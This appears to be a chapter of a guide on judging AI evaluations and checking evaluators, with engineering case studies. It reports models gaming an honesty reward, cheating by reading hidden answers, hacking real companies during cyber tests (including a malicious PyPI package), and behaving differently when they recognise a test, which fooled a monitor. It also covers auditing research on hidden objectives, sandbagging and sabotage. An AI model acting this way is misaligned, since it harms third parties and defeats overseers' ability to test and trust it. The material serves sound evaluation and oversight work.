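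Results on short tasks can be a poor guide to when AI will manage longer ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who saw only the first jump could badly misjudge how soon to expect the second.

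### A different version or a different set-up

A few days of training can change a model enough to make a test result out of date. While training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic discarded three days of training and went back to a version from before the model had learned to do this. An evaluator that had tested the earlier version could have truthfully reported finding no such behaviour, but the report would have been wrong about the model three days later.

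In this case the developer noticed the change and reversed it. Readers of a published result often have less information. METR's page labels its measurement of Mythos Preview "early", which presumably means that METR tested an unfinished version. Anyone who applies that figure to the finished model is extrapolating, though perhaps not very far.

Safeguards also change between the test and the release, usually on purpose. Evaluators normally test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. A bad result therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary customer could get the same help, and the test provides no evidence about whether the safeguards work.

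Elicitation is harder to judge because a success shows that the model has an ability, while a failure may only show that the set-up was poor. METR tries different sets of tools on a few practice tasks before running the real test. Even a sensible choice, such as allowing web access, can go wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, once with web access and once without. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web access, but with it produced no valid answer because it kept reaching the limit on how much it could write. Another model, GLM 5.3, solved 26 problems without web access and only 21 with it, largely because of an early sign error in a group of linked problems.

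Each agent attempted each problem only once per condition, so chance may explain much of this. But an evaluator testing for a dangerous ability could easily have stopped after the worse attempt and passed an agent that had the ability, especially if the developer had given the evaluator only a few days.

### Single tries and consistent answers

A score is useful only if repeating the test would give roughly the same result. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) notes that a model may answer differently when someone repeats exactly the same question, or when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a name. The paper argues that if the model's behaviour varies a lot in either way, the test can't predict what the model will do, even on the test's own questions.

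*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation together. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. With four tries, they could solve every family. But when a family counted only if the model was right every time, on repeated tries and on all the variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

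The single-try figure suggests that these models fail about one time in 33. By the stricter count, they were unreliable on 19 of the 136 families, or about one in seven. Each family requires sixteen answers, four tries at each of four variants. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The measured average is much higher than 61%, so the mistakes must cluster. The models handle most families perfectly and fail repeatedly on a few. Someone who asks the model twice to catch mistakes is therefore likely to get a second wrong answer in the same places.

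The 14% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to be hard for AI and kept only starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a system that handles only text may be more consistent.

#### Which figure a safety decision needs

The right figure depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm, and on who gets to try again:

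- If a person checks every answer, the single-try score is a fair guide to how many corrections to expect.
- If a single wrong answer can hurt someone, as when software sets a drug dose automatically, the sponsor needs the share of cases that the model gets right every time.
- If the danger is that the model helps an attacker, the sponsor needs the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in many tries.

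An attacker can try repeatedly and discard the failures. If a model has a 5% chance of producing a working attack on each try and the tries are independent, it has a 64% chance of producing at least one in 20 tries (1 − 0.95^20). Reporting only the 5% would make the model look much safer than it is. This reasoning assumes the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which is easy when breaking into a computer and much harder when following instructions for growing a pathogen.

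A sponsor can't answer either safety question directly from METR's 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A sponsor that needed reliability would want to know which group a particular task belonged to, and the horizon doesn't show that.

Demonstrating high reliability also takes a lot of testing. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task length. A simple calculation gives a similar number. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tasks without a failure (0.99^300), so a run with no failures is fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. To get equally strong evidence that the rate is below one in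 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 tasks with no failures.

### When the answer key is wrong

These calculations assume the evaluator marks answers correctly. METR points out that if 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. When Chandra and colleagues first marked the physics problems, they thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. They rechecked these with the physicists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each case. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

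The number of wrong markings is not given, but even a few would have changed the result considerably. With four, Astra would have scored 45 out of 50 and appeared to fail five times as many problems as it did. In a test of a dangerous ability, a mistake in this direction makes the model look safer.

Chandra and colleagues found the errors because the model and the experts disagreed, and they had less reason to recheck answers on which the two agreed. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so a model could in principle make the same mistake as the answer key and be marked correct. The problems ask for numbers that are hard to guess, which makes an accidental match unlikely but doesn't rule out a shared error in the method.

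*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines a similar problem in VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures. In a sample of 50,000 questions, the people who had answered them disputed the official answer to 20% of the questions that asked for a number, and to 52% of the number questions that every model failed. For questions that asked for neither a number nor a yes or no, the share rose from 34% to 79%. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, since people can reasonably describe a picture in different ways. Still, a sponsor should not assume that the questions a strong model fails are the hardest ones, because many of them may be flawed.

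Scores can also be too high. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In its time-horizon tests, METR searches for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people then decide how to score them. Their decision can change what the score means. A model that solves a hacking exercise by breaking into the computer that holds the answers has shown a skill that a safety evaluator should want to know about, even though it isn't the skill the exercise was testing.

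### A test environment that nobody had checked

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the contractor whose test environments were involved. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

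In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

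Nobody had carefully checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records from its evaluations, after the event and by automated means. Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as any sponsor that depends on a contractor. It had not verified a basic fact about the environment, and it repeated the mistake to the model as an instruction. (This is Anthropic's account. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and METR has agreed to carry out an independent one.)

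The open connection also made the test results unreliable. The tests were supposed to show whether a model could break into a particular simulated network. If the model attacked a real company and never found the hidden information, the run would have counted as a failure, even though the model had done what the evaluation was meant to warn about.

Even Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed one. According to the company's September assessment, the first review covered about 141,000 runs found by an AI agent, which overlooked a set of records. Anthropic found these records in August while preparing material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in another environment by the same contractor. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

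Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment has no unintended connection, and to first let the model try to escape under close supervision. It also asks them to check that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target will often look for another target.

### Models that recognise a test

In the incidents, models treated real systems as part of a test, but evaluators more often worry that a model will recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic ran into this problem when it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to see how other models would act. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In every case, though, the newer models had first written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic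 is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a model concludes it is in a test in a share r of cases. Its overall rate of harmful behaviour is then

r × (rate when it thinks it is in a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

If the model always recognises the evaluation as a test, r is 1 and the second part disappears, so the evaluator learns nothing about how often the model does harm when it doesn't recognise a test, which is the rate that matters most in use. With invented numbers, a model might do harm in 30% of the cases it takes to be tests and 2% of the others. It would score 30%, but if it mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, its true rate is about 3.4%. Another model might do harm in 1% of the cases it takes to be tests and 10% of the others. It would score 1%, but if it also mistakes 5% of real cases for tests,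 its true rate is about 9.6%.

Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had explained the attacks by saying that the models thought the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which looks for recklessness and sabotage in a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

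Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain in its testing.

### From test tasks to real work

Test tasks usually have a clear goal and an answer that software can check, but much real work has neither. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported.

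Chandra and colleagues are similarly careful about Astra's 98%. They think AI agents may now calculate better than the best human physicists, but they point out that calculation comes late in research, after somebody has found a question worth asking. In their experience, agents choose uninteresting problems and are poor at switching to better ones, though the researchers say they can't put a number on this.

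Naam makes a broader version of the argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the models complete much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. Records of actual use are closer to what most sponsors need to know, but they depend on which tasks people choose to give the models, so they may understate what a determined attacker could get from the models.

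Some dangerous tasks are easier in the real world than in a test. The models in the Anthropic incidents got into real organisations through weak passwords and pages that required no password. Opus 4.7 broke into a real company after it had struggled to reach its simulated target. An evaluator that sets only difficult exercises could truthfully report that a model fails most of them, even if the model could break into many poorly protected businesses. So a sponsor can't assume that test scores always overstate the real danger and discount them all by the same amount.

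### Why the comparison with an engineering model breaks down

In the Columbia case, anyone who compared the volumes could see that the foam was about 400 times larger than anything in Crater's tests. AI evaluations rarely have an agreed validated range. Nobody can calculate how far a hospital's use of a model falls outside the range tested, because there is no accepted list of the quantities that matter and most of them have no unit. The closest thing to a unit is the time a task takes a person, but Fithian's results show that equal steps on that scale are not equally hard. METR has acknowledged that the range of tasks its set represents is not very well defined, and that different reasonable extrapolations could lead to quite different trends.

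Validation also requires comparing test results with reality. Investigators could fire foam at a shuttle wing, but nobody can let a model assist in a biological attack to check a test result. The break-ins accidentally gave Anthropic such a comparison, and its earlier tests did badly. Unlike foam, an AI model might also behave differently because it is being measured.

For an AI evaluation, then, calling a condition of use "inside" the tested range usually means only that it matches a condition of the test, not that anyone has shown the method to be accurate under it. Listing the conditions is still worthwhile because a sponsor can do most of it without technical expertise and can ask the evaluator about each difference.

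### The limits of an imaginary evaluation

Suppose a software company hires an evaluator to find out whether its new model could break into corporate networks without human help. The model solves 4 of 40 exercises, and the evaluator concludes that it poses little danger. Only one of the conditions below matches how people will use the model.

| Tested condition | Condition of use | Inside or outside | Consequence |
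|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in English | Instructions in English | Inside | The company needs no adjustment for language. |
| Version saved on 1 March | Version released on 20 March, after more training | Outside | The model may have gained abilities. The evaluator should repeat the main exercises on the released version. |
| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Outside, on purpose | The score shows what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards, not how well they work. |
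| Evaluator's tools, four hours per exercise | Attackers' own tools, no time limit | Outside | The 36 failures don't prove that the model lacks the ability. |
| One try per exercise | Hundreds of tries | Outside | The company needs the share of exercises that the model solves at least once in many tries. |
| Exercises that take an expert up to 8 hours | Attacks that take an expert several weeks | Outside | The low score is somewhat reassuring, since longer attacks are generally harder. A score near 100% would have set no upper limit. |
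| Simulated networks with one difficult flaw each | Real networks, some with weak passwords | Outside | Real targets may be easier, so the score may understate the danger. |
| No internet access, which the evaluator confirmed before each run | Open internet | Outside | The score is a fair record of the exercises, but it doesn't cover what the model could find or attack online. |
| Model wrote in most runs that it was in a test | Model has less reason to think so | Unknown | The model may behave better or worse in use, and the score can't show which. |

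## Checking an evaluator's work without repeating it

A sponsor who knows an evaluation's limits may still not know whether the evaluator did the work well. Most sponsors can't repeat the whole evaluation, but several checks that take less work can catch particular kinds of mistake. The oil company BP could have used some of them in April 2010, before its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers.

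### The cement tests before the Deepwater Horizon blowout

BP hired Halliburton to seal the bottom of the well with cement, and Halliburton also tested the cement, so it was evaluating its own product. The two companies chose foamed cement, which is wet cement with fine nitrogen bubbles mixed in. The bubbles make it lighter and less likely to fracture the rock around the well. If they merge or escape before the cement sets, it can end up porous enough to let oil and gas through.

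To test for this, technicians foam a sample, let it set in a cylinder and measure its density at the top and bottom. Both ends should match the planned density, which at Macondo was 14.5 pounds per gallon. The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential inquiry, found records of four such tests. (Conditioning means stirring the wet cement, often while heating it, before foaming.)

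| Test in 2010 | Density at top and bottom | Conditioning | Did BP get the result before the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 and 17.6 | None | No |
| 17 February | 15.9 and 15.9 | 2 hours | Yes |
| 13 April | 15.7 and 15.1 | 1.5 hours | No |
| 18 April | 15.0 and 15.0 | 3 hours | No |

The cement failed the first three tests, and the fourth result was borderline at best. On 8 March, BP received the 17 February result in a laboratory report attached to an email about plans for cementing part of the well. Halliburton sent the same report again on 1 April. Its laboratory reports had no summary, overall verdict or reference values. Someone who didn't know the target density could easily have mistaken two equal densities for a success. The chief counsel found no indication that Halliburton had pointed out the problem or that BP had asked about it, according to the Los Angeles Times'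 *Tests warned of cement problems before well's blowout*. A BP representative later said, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

After the accident, the inquiry asked Chevron's laboratory to test the same recipe. Gardner (2010) reported in *Cement Testing Results* that Chevron ran nine foam tests under varied conditions and never got a stable foam. The chief counsel concluded that the cement in the well had very likely been unstable. But laboratory tests can't reproduce a well exactly, and other things also went wrong that day.

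Halliburton disputed nearly all of this. It said that the February recipe was different and that its laboratory had used the wrong amount of cement blend in the first April test. According to Halliburton, the second April test showed that the agreed mixture was stable, but BP then changed the mixture and nobody ran a stability test on the new one. Halliburton suggested that Chevron's results differed because Chevron had used different materials, while Halliburton's own tests had used the blend from the rig (Snow, 2010, *Tests suggest Macondo cement was unstable, commission told*). Halliburton (2011) also accused the inquiry of selectively omitting information the company had provided.

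The point about February has some force, because that recipe contained about twice as much retarder, a chemical that slows setting, and extra retarder can make foam less stable. But the reply doesn't help BP's decision to go ahead. If Halliburton was right about everything, the three failures didn't count and the only success was for a different mixture. Nobody then had any evidence that the cement they were about to pump would be stable. The Associated Press' *Halliburton Skipped Crucial Test Before BP Blowout* reports that Halliburton acknowledged not testing the final mixture for stability. (The inquiry's own chapter is inconsistent on this, since its text and its table give different amounts of retarder for the last test.)

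### Every test run, with its meaning stated

A sponsor can require the evaluator to report every test it ran, including the ones it repeated or abandoned. The evaluator should also write down in advance what counts as a pass, and explain in plain words what each result means for the sponsor's decision.

Halliburton could have done this with a little arithmetic. The cement weighed 16.7 pounds per gallon before foaming. Ignoring the weight of the gas, each gallon of that cement needed about 0.15 gallons of gas to bring the density down to 14.5 (16.7 ÷ 14.5 − 1). The sample weighed 15.9 pounds per gallon, so it held only about 0.05 gallons of gas for each gallon of unfoamed cement. Halliburton could have told BP in the report that the sample held about a third of the gas it needed. A drilling engineer would have found that much harder to overlook than two equal numbers.

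The sponsor needs to see the failed runs because a passing result alone doesn't show how many attempts it took. Even a bad product will probably pass if the evaluator repeats the test enough times. For example, if it has a 20% chance of passing any one test (an invented figure), it has a 59% chance of passing at least one of four (1 − 0.8^4).

On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the crew lowered the pressure in the well to check for leaks into it, and the pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Everyone involved now agrees that this meant the cement had failed. The crew then repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow for 30 minutes and accepted that result. People can repeat a failed test in good faith, because sometimes the test failed only because it was done badly. The evaluator should therefore give a written reason for each repeat and leave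 the earlier result in the report.

A sponsor can't be certain that the list of tests is complete, but the laboratory's numbering can suggest that some are missing. The two February tests were numbered 65112/1 and 65112/3, and Halliburton sent BP only the second. Anyone who saw that number could have asked about the earlier ones. Numbering won't reveal every missing test, since both April tests had the same number.

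BP had also received a warning about Halliburton's laboratory reports from Cemtech, a consultancy it hired in 2007 to review one of Halliburton's foamed cement jobs. Cemtech complained that the reports were hard to evaluate, often incomplete and submitted without supporting data. The chief counsel found no sign that BP had pressed Halliburton to improve them.

### A second laboratory for the decisive test

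The sponsor can pay another laboratory to repeat only the most important test, usually the one whose opposite result would reverse the decision. At Macondo, the choice of test would have mattered a great deal because many of Chevron's other results, such as how long the cement took to thicken, agreed reasonably well with Halliburton's. If BP had paid to repeat only those tests, it would have been wrongly reassured.

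Random back-checks, like those in the Gujarat trial, can miss the decisive test for the same reason. If a contractor runs ten kinds of tests and the sponsor repeats two at random, the sponsor will miss the one that matters 80% of the time. Back-checks work better when an evaluator takes the same measurement hundreds of times and any of the readings could be careless or invented. They probably wouldn't have exposed the February problem, because Halliburton and BP failed to act on the densities, and nothing suggests that the laboratory had recorded them wrongly.

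A second laboratory also needs the right materials. After the accident, BP hired CSI Laboratories, but Halliburton refused to give CSI its proprietary additives. CSI had to use substitutes, and Halliburton then objected that the formula was wrong. Chevron got Halliburton's additives, but from stock rather than from the rig. Halliburton also declined to explain exactly how it had run its tests, so Chevron had to try a range of procedures. A sponsor should get samples and a written procedure before the work starts, while the contractor still wants the contract. For an AI model, this means getting access to the same version that the evaluator tested, with the same tools and settings.

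It also helps if the contractor accepts the second laboratory's competence before anyone knows the results. Halliburton had agreed that Chevron's laboratory was highly qualified, which left it with little to dispute except the materials.

### Changing the inputs

In a *sensitivity analysis*, someone changes the doubtful inputs of an evaluation to see whether the answer changes too. The sponsor can request this analysis without understanding the calculation. It can ask the evaluator which choices could reasonably have been different, and how much each would have to change before a pass became a failure.

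Conditioning time was such a choice at Macondo. Halliburton's laboratory used a different time in each of four tests without stating why, and the only result that could arguably count as a pass came after the longest. Several industry experts told the Commission's lawyers that laboratories should not condition this kind of cement at all before a foam test, because crews don't usually stir it before adding the gas. Halliburton replied that it had based the time on how long the cement would take to pump, but when asked for scientific support, it cited only a standard for cement without foam.

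If BP had known about all four tests, it could have asked whether the cement would still pass after an hour's conditioning, or with none. The four results don't answer this, because the amount of retarder also changed. A proper analysis would change one input at a time and then try the plausible combinations. Chevron came closer to this by testing cement with no conditioning and with several conditioning schedules, including one of three hours, and the foam was unstable every time.

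Sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion depends on a fragile assumption, but it can't reveal a fault that affects every version of the calculation. The engineers who assessed the foam strike on Columbia tried several scenarios, but they used the same unsuitable kind of equation for all of them.

### Asking an expert for reasons to reject

BP employed a cementing expert, and the Macondo team consulted him on other matters but never asked him to review the recipe for the foamed cement. When he saw it after the accident, he immediately raised several concerns. For example, he was surprised that it included a defoamer, an additive that suppresses foam.

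A sponsor gets more from a reviewer by asking for the strongest case against accepting the work than by asking for comments. A reviewer asked for comments may correct a few details and stop there, especially if the launch date is close. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case took this adversarial approach and found that its tests were too narrow for its claim. This kind of review is good at finding a missing step, an unsuitable method or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but poor at finding false measurements, because the reviewer usually works from the evaluator's numbers.

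A capable reviewer will find something wrong with almost any evaluation, so the sponsor should also ask the reviewer which objections ought to change the decision and what test would settle each one. The contractor should then answer those objections in writing, preferably with the test results.

### Tests with a known answer

In a *known-answer test*, the sponsor gives the evaluator a case whose answer the sponsor already knows. For example, the sponsor might plant ten flaws in a copy of a system and count how many the evaluator reports. The sponsor only has to compare the evaluator's answers with the known ones, so this is one of the few ways to measure an evaluator's skill without having that skill.

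If the evaluator finds each flaw with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all n of them with probability p^n. A poor evaluator can therefore get a perfect score by luck. To see how poor it could plausibly be, the sponsor looks for the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If an evaluator finds all ten planted flaws, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 74%, so it might still miss a quarter of flaws like them. If it finds only nine of the ten, the bound drops to about 61%. An evaluator would have to find all of 59 planted flaws to raise the bound to about 95%.

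The sponsor should mix in some sound cases too. Otherwise, an evaluator could get a perfect score by condemning everything.

#### Planted flaws in language models

AI researchers have run several tests of this kind, which they call auditing games. In the best-known one, from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a form of *reward hacking* and to conceal that objective. In reward hacking, a model pursues a high score instead of the result the score is meant to measure. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with various auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

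This was encouraging, but it involved only one planted flaw. The result is some evidence of how often a team would find that flaw, but almost no evidence of what share of different flaws a team would find. People also can't repeat the same game, because they know the answer afterwards, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that there are too few expert auditors for meaningful statistics.

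Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures may be too high because Anthropic had also used that game while developing the agent. Another agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person still had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. By the same reasoning as before, the lower bound on this agent's success rate is about 39%.

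Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to test whether an AI agent could find hidden behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, using two methods to plant each one and two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent then investigated each model many times with different sets of tools. For the same 14 behaviours, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on average under the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% under the hardest. The scoring was also generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A sponsor given ten guesses about a real model wouldn't know which to believe.

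*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included sound models. One team trained some models to *sandbag*, or hide their abilities during tests, and gave others harmless oddities to make them look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers among five models. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three sound models. It did slightly better when it was also allowed to train the models, but still got most of them wrong. The researchers consider their sample too small to estimate a detection rate.

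A more recent game went much better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a light version of its pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The human auditor, helped by an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. But catching three saboteurs out of three gives a lower bound of only 37% on the detection rate, and Anthropic had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

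The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was plain in individual conversations, but the agent left it out when it summarised thousands of them. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A sponsor could do the same by asking for the twenty worst records as well as the summary.

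### What a pass is worth

A favourable result should reassure the sponsor only as far as unsafe systems are less likely than safe ones to get it. Let π be the chance that the system is dangerous before the evaluation, f the share of dangerous systems that pass, and s the share of safe systems that pass. The chance that a system is dangerous even though it passed is

P(dangerous | pass) = πf ÷ (πf + (1 − π)s)

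Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and 90% of the safe ones, or 810, pass an evaluation. If 5% of the dangerous systems also pass, 5 of the 815 passing systems are dangerous, or 0.6%. If half the dangerous systems pass, the share rises to 5.8%. If the evaluation can't distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, 90% of the dangerous systems pass too, and a passing system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the evaluation.

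A known-answer test can give a cautious value for f. The table assumes that the evaluator found every planted flaw, and that a dangerous system passes if the evaluator misses its flaw. The 10% starting chance and the 90% pass rate for safe systems stay the same.

| Planted flaws, all found | Lower bound on detection | Chance of danger after a pass, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 7.2% |
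| 10 | 74% | 3.1% |
| 36 | 92% | 1.0% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.6% |

The last column is pessimistic, since the evaluator may be much better than its lower bound, but it is still useful for planning. For example, a sponsor that wants to show that the chance of danger after a pass is below 1% can see that ten planted flaws won't be enough, however well the evaluator does.

The starting chance that a system is dangerous is usually the weakest number in the calculation, so the sponsor should try a range of values. If half of dangerous systems pass, a starting chance of 1% falls to about 0.6% after a pass, and one of 30% falls to about 19%. When experts disagree that much about the starting chance, one may support a launch after the pass while another opposes it.

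### How these checks fail

Known-answer tests mislead if the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, so a sponsor can't tell whether 51% or 22% is closer to the truth. Redwood Research similarly says of AI companies' assessments of their own models that auditing games have often gone well, but that it is unclear how far the results apply in reality.

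People who plant flaws may also choose the kinds that come to mind easily. The grading instructions in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) list bugs, leaked data and grading errors as the flaws that auditors usually suspect. Auditors usually miss a comparison that nobody ran, a deliberately narrow search, or a weak method chosen over a strong one. These are all omissions, so nothing on the page looks wrong. A sponsor could remove a necessary test from an old evaluation and see whether the evaluator asks for it. It could also use a past case in which a system passed and later failed, as long as the evaluator won't recognise it.

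Hiring a second evaluator adds little if both use the same method. If 10% of systems are dangerous, and each evaluator passes half of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones, one pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 5.8%. A second pass lowers it to 3.3% if the evaluators' mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 5.8% if they always make the same mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want several accredited auditors at their highest level of assurance, on the assumption that at least one is honest and competent. But honest and competent auditors can all miss a flaw if none of their tests can detect it. The sponsor can check for this by giving both evaluators the same planted flaws and counting how many they both miss. If they miss the same ones, the sponsor should look for an evaluator with a different method.

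An expert reviewer is much less useful if the contractor chooses the reviewer. Even if each expert in a field has a 60% chance of objecting to an analysis, a contractor that can quietly approach five of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one who doesn't object (1 − 0.6^5). That reviewer may be sincere, but the sponsor will never hear from the others. A reviewer may also sign without reading the work, as the Ministry of Defence's adviser did with the Nimrod safety case. The sponsor should therefore choose the reviewer and ask for written objections. If it doesn't know the field well enough to choose one, it can make the contractor name every expert it approached, and then ask each of them directly what they thought.
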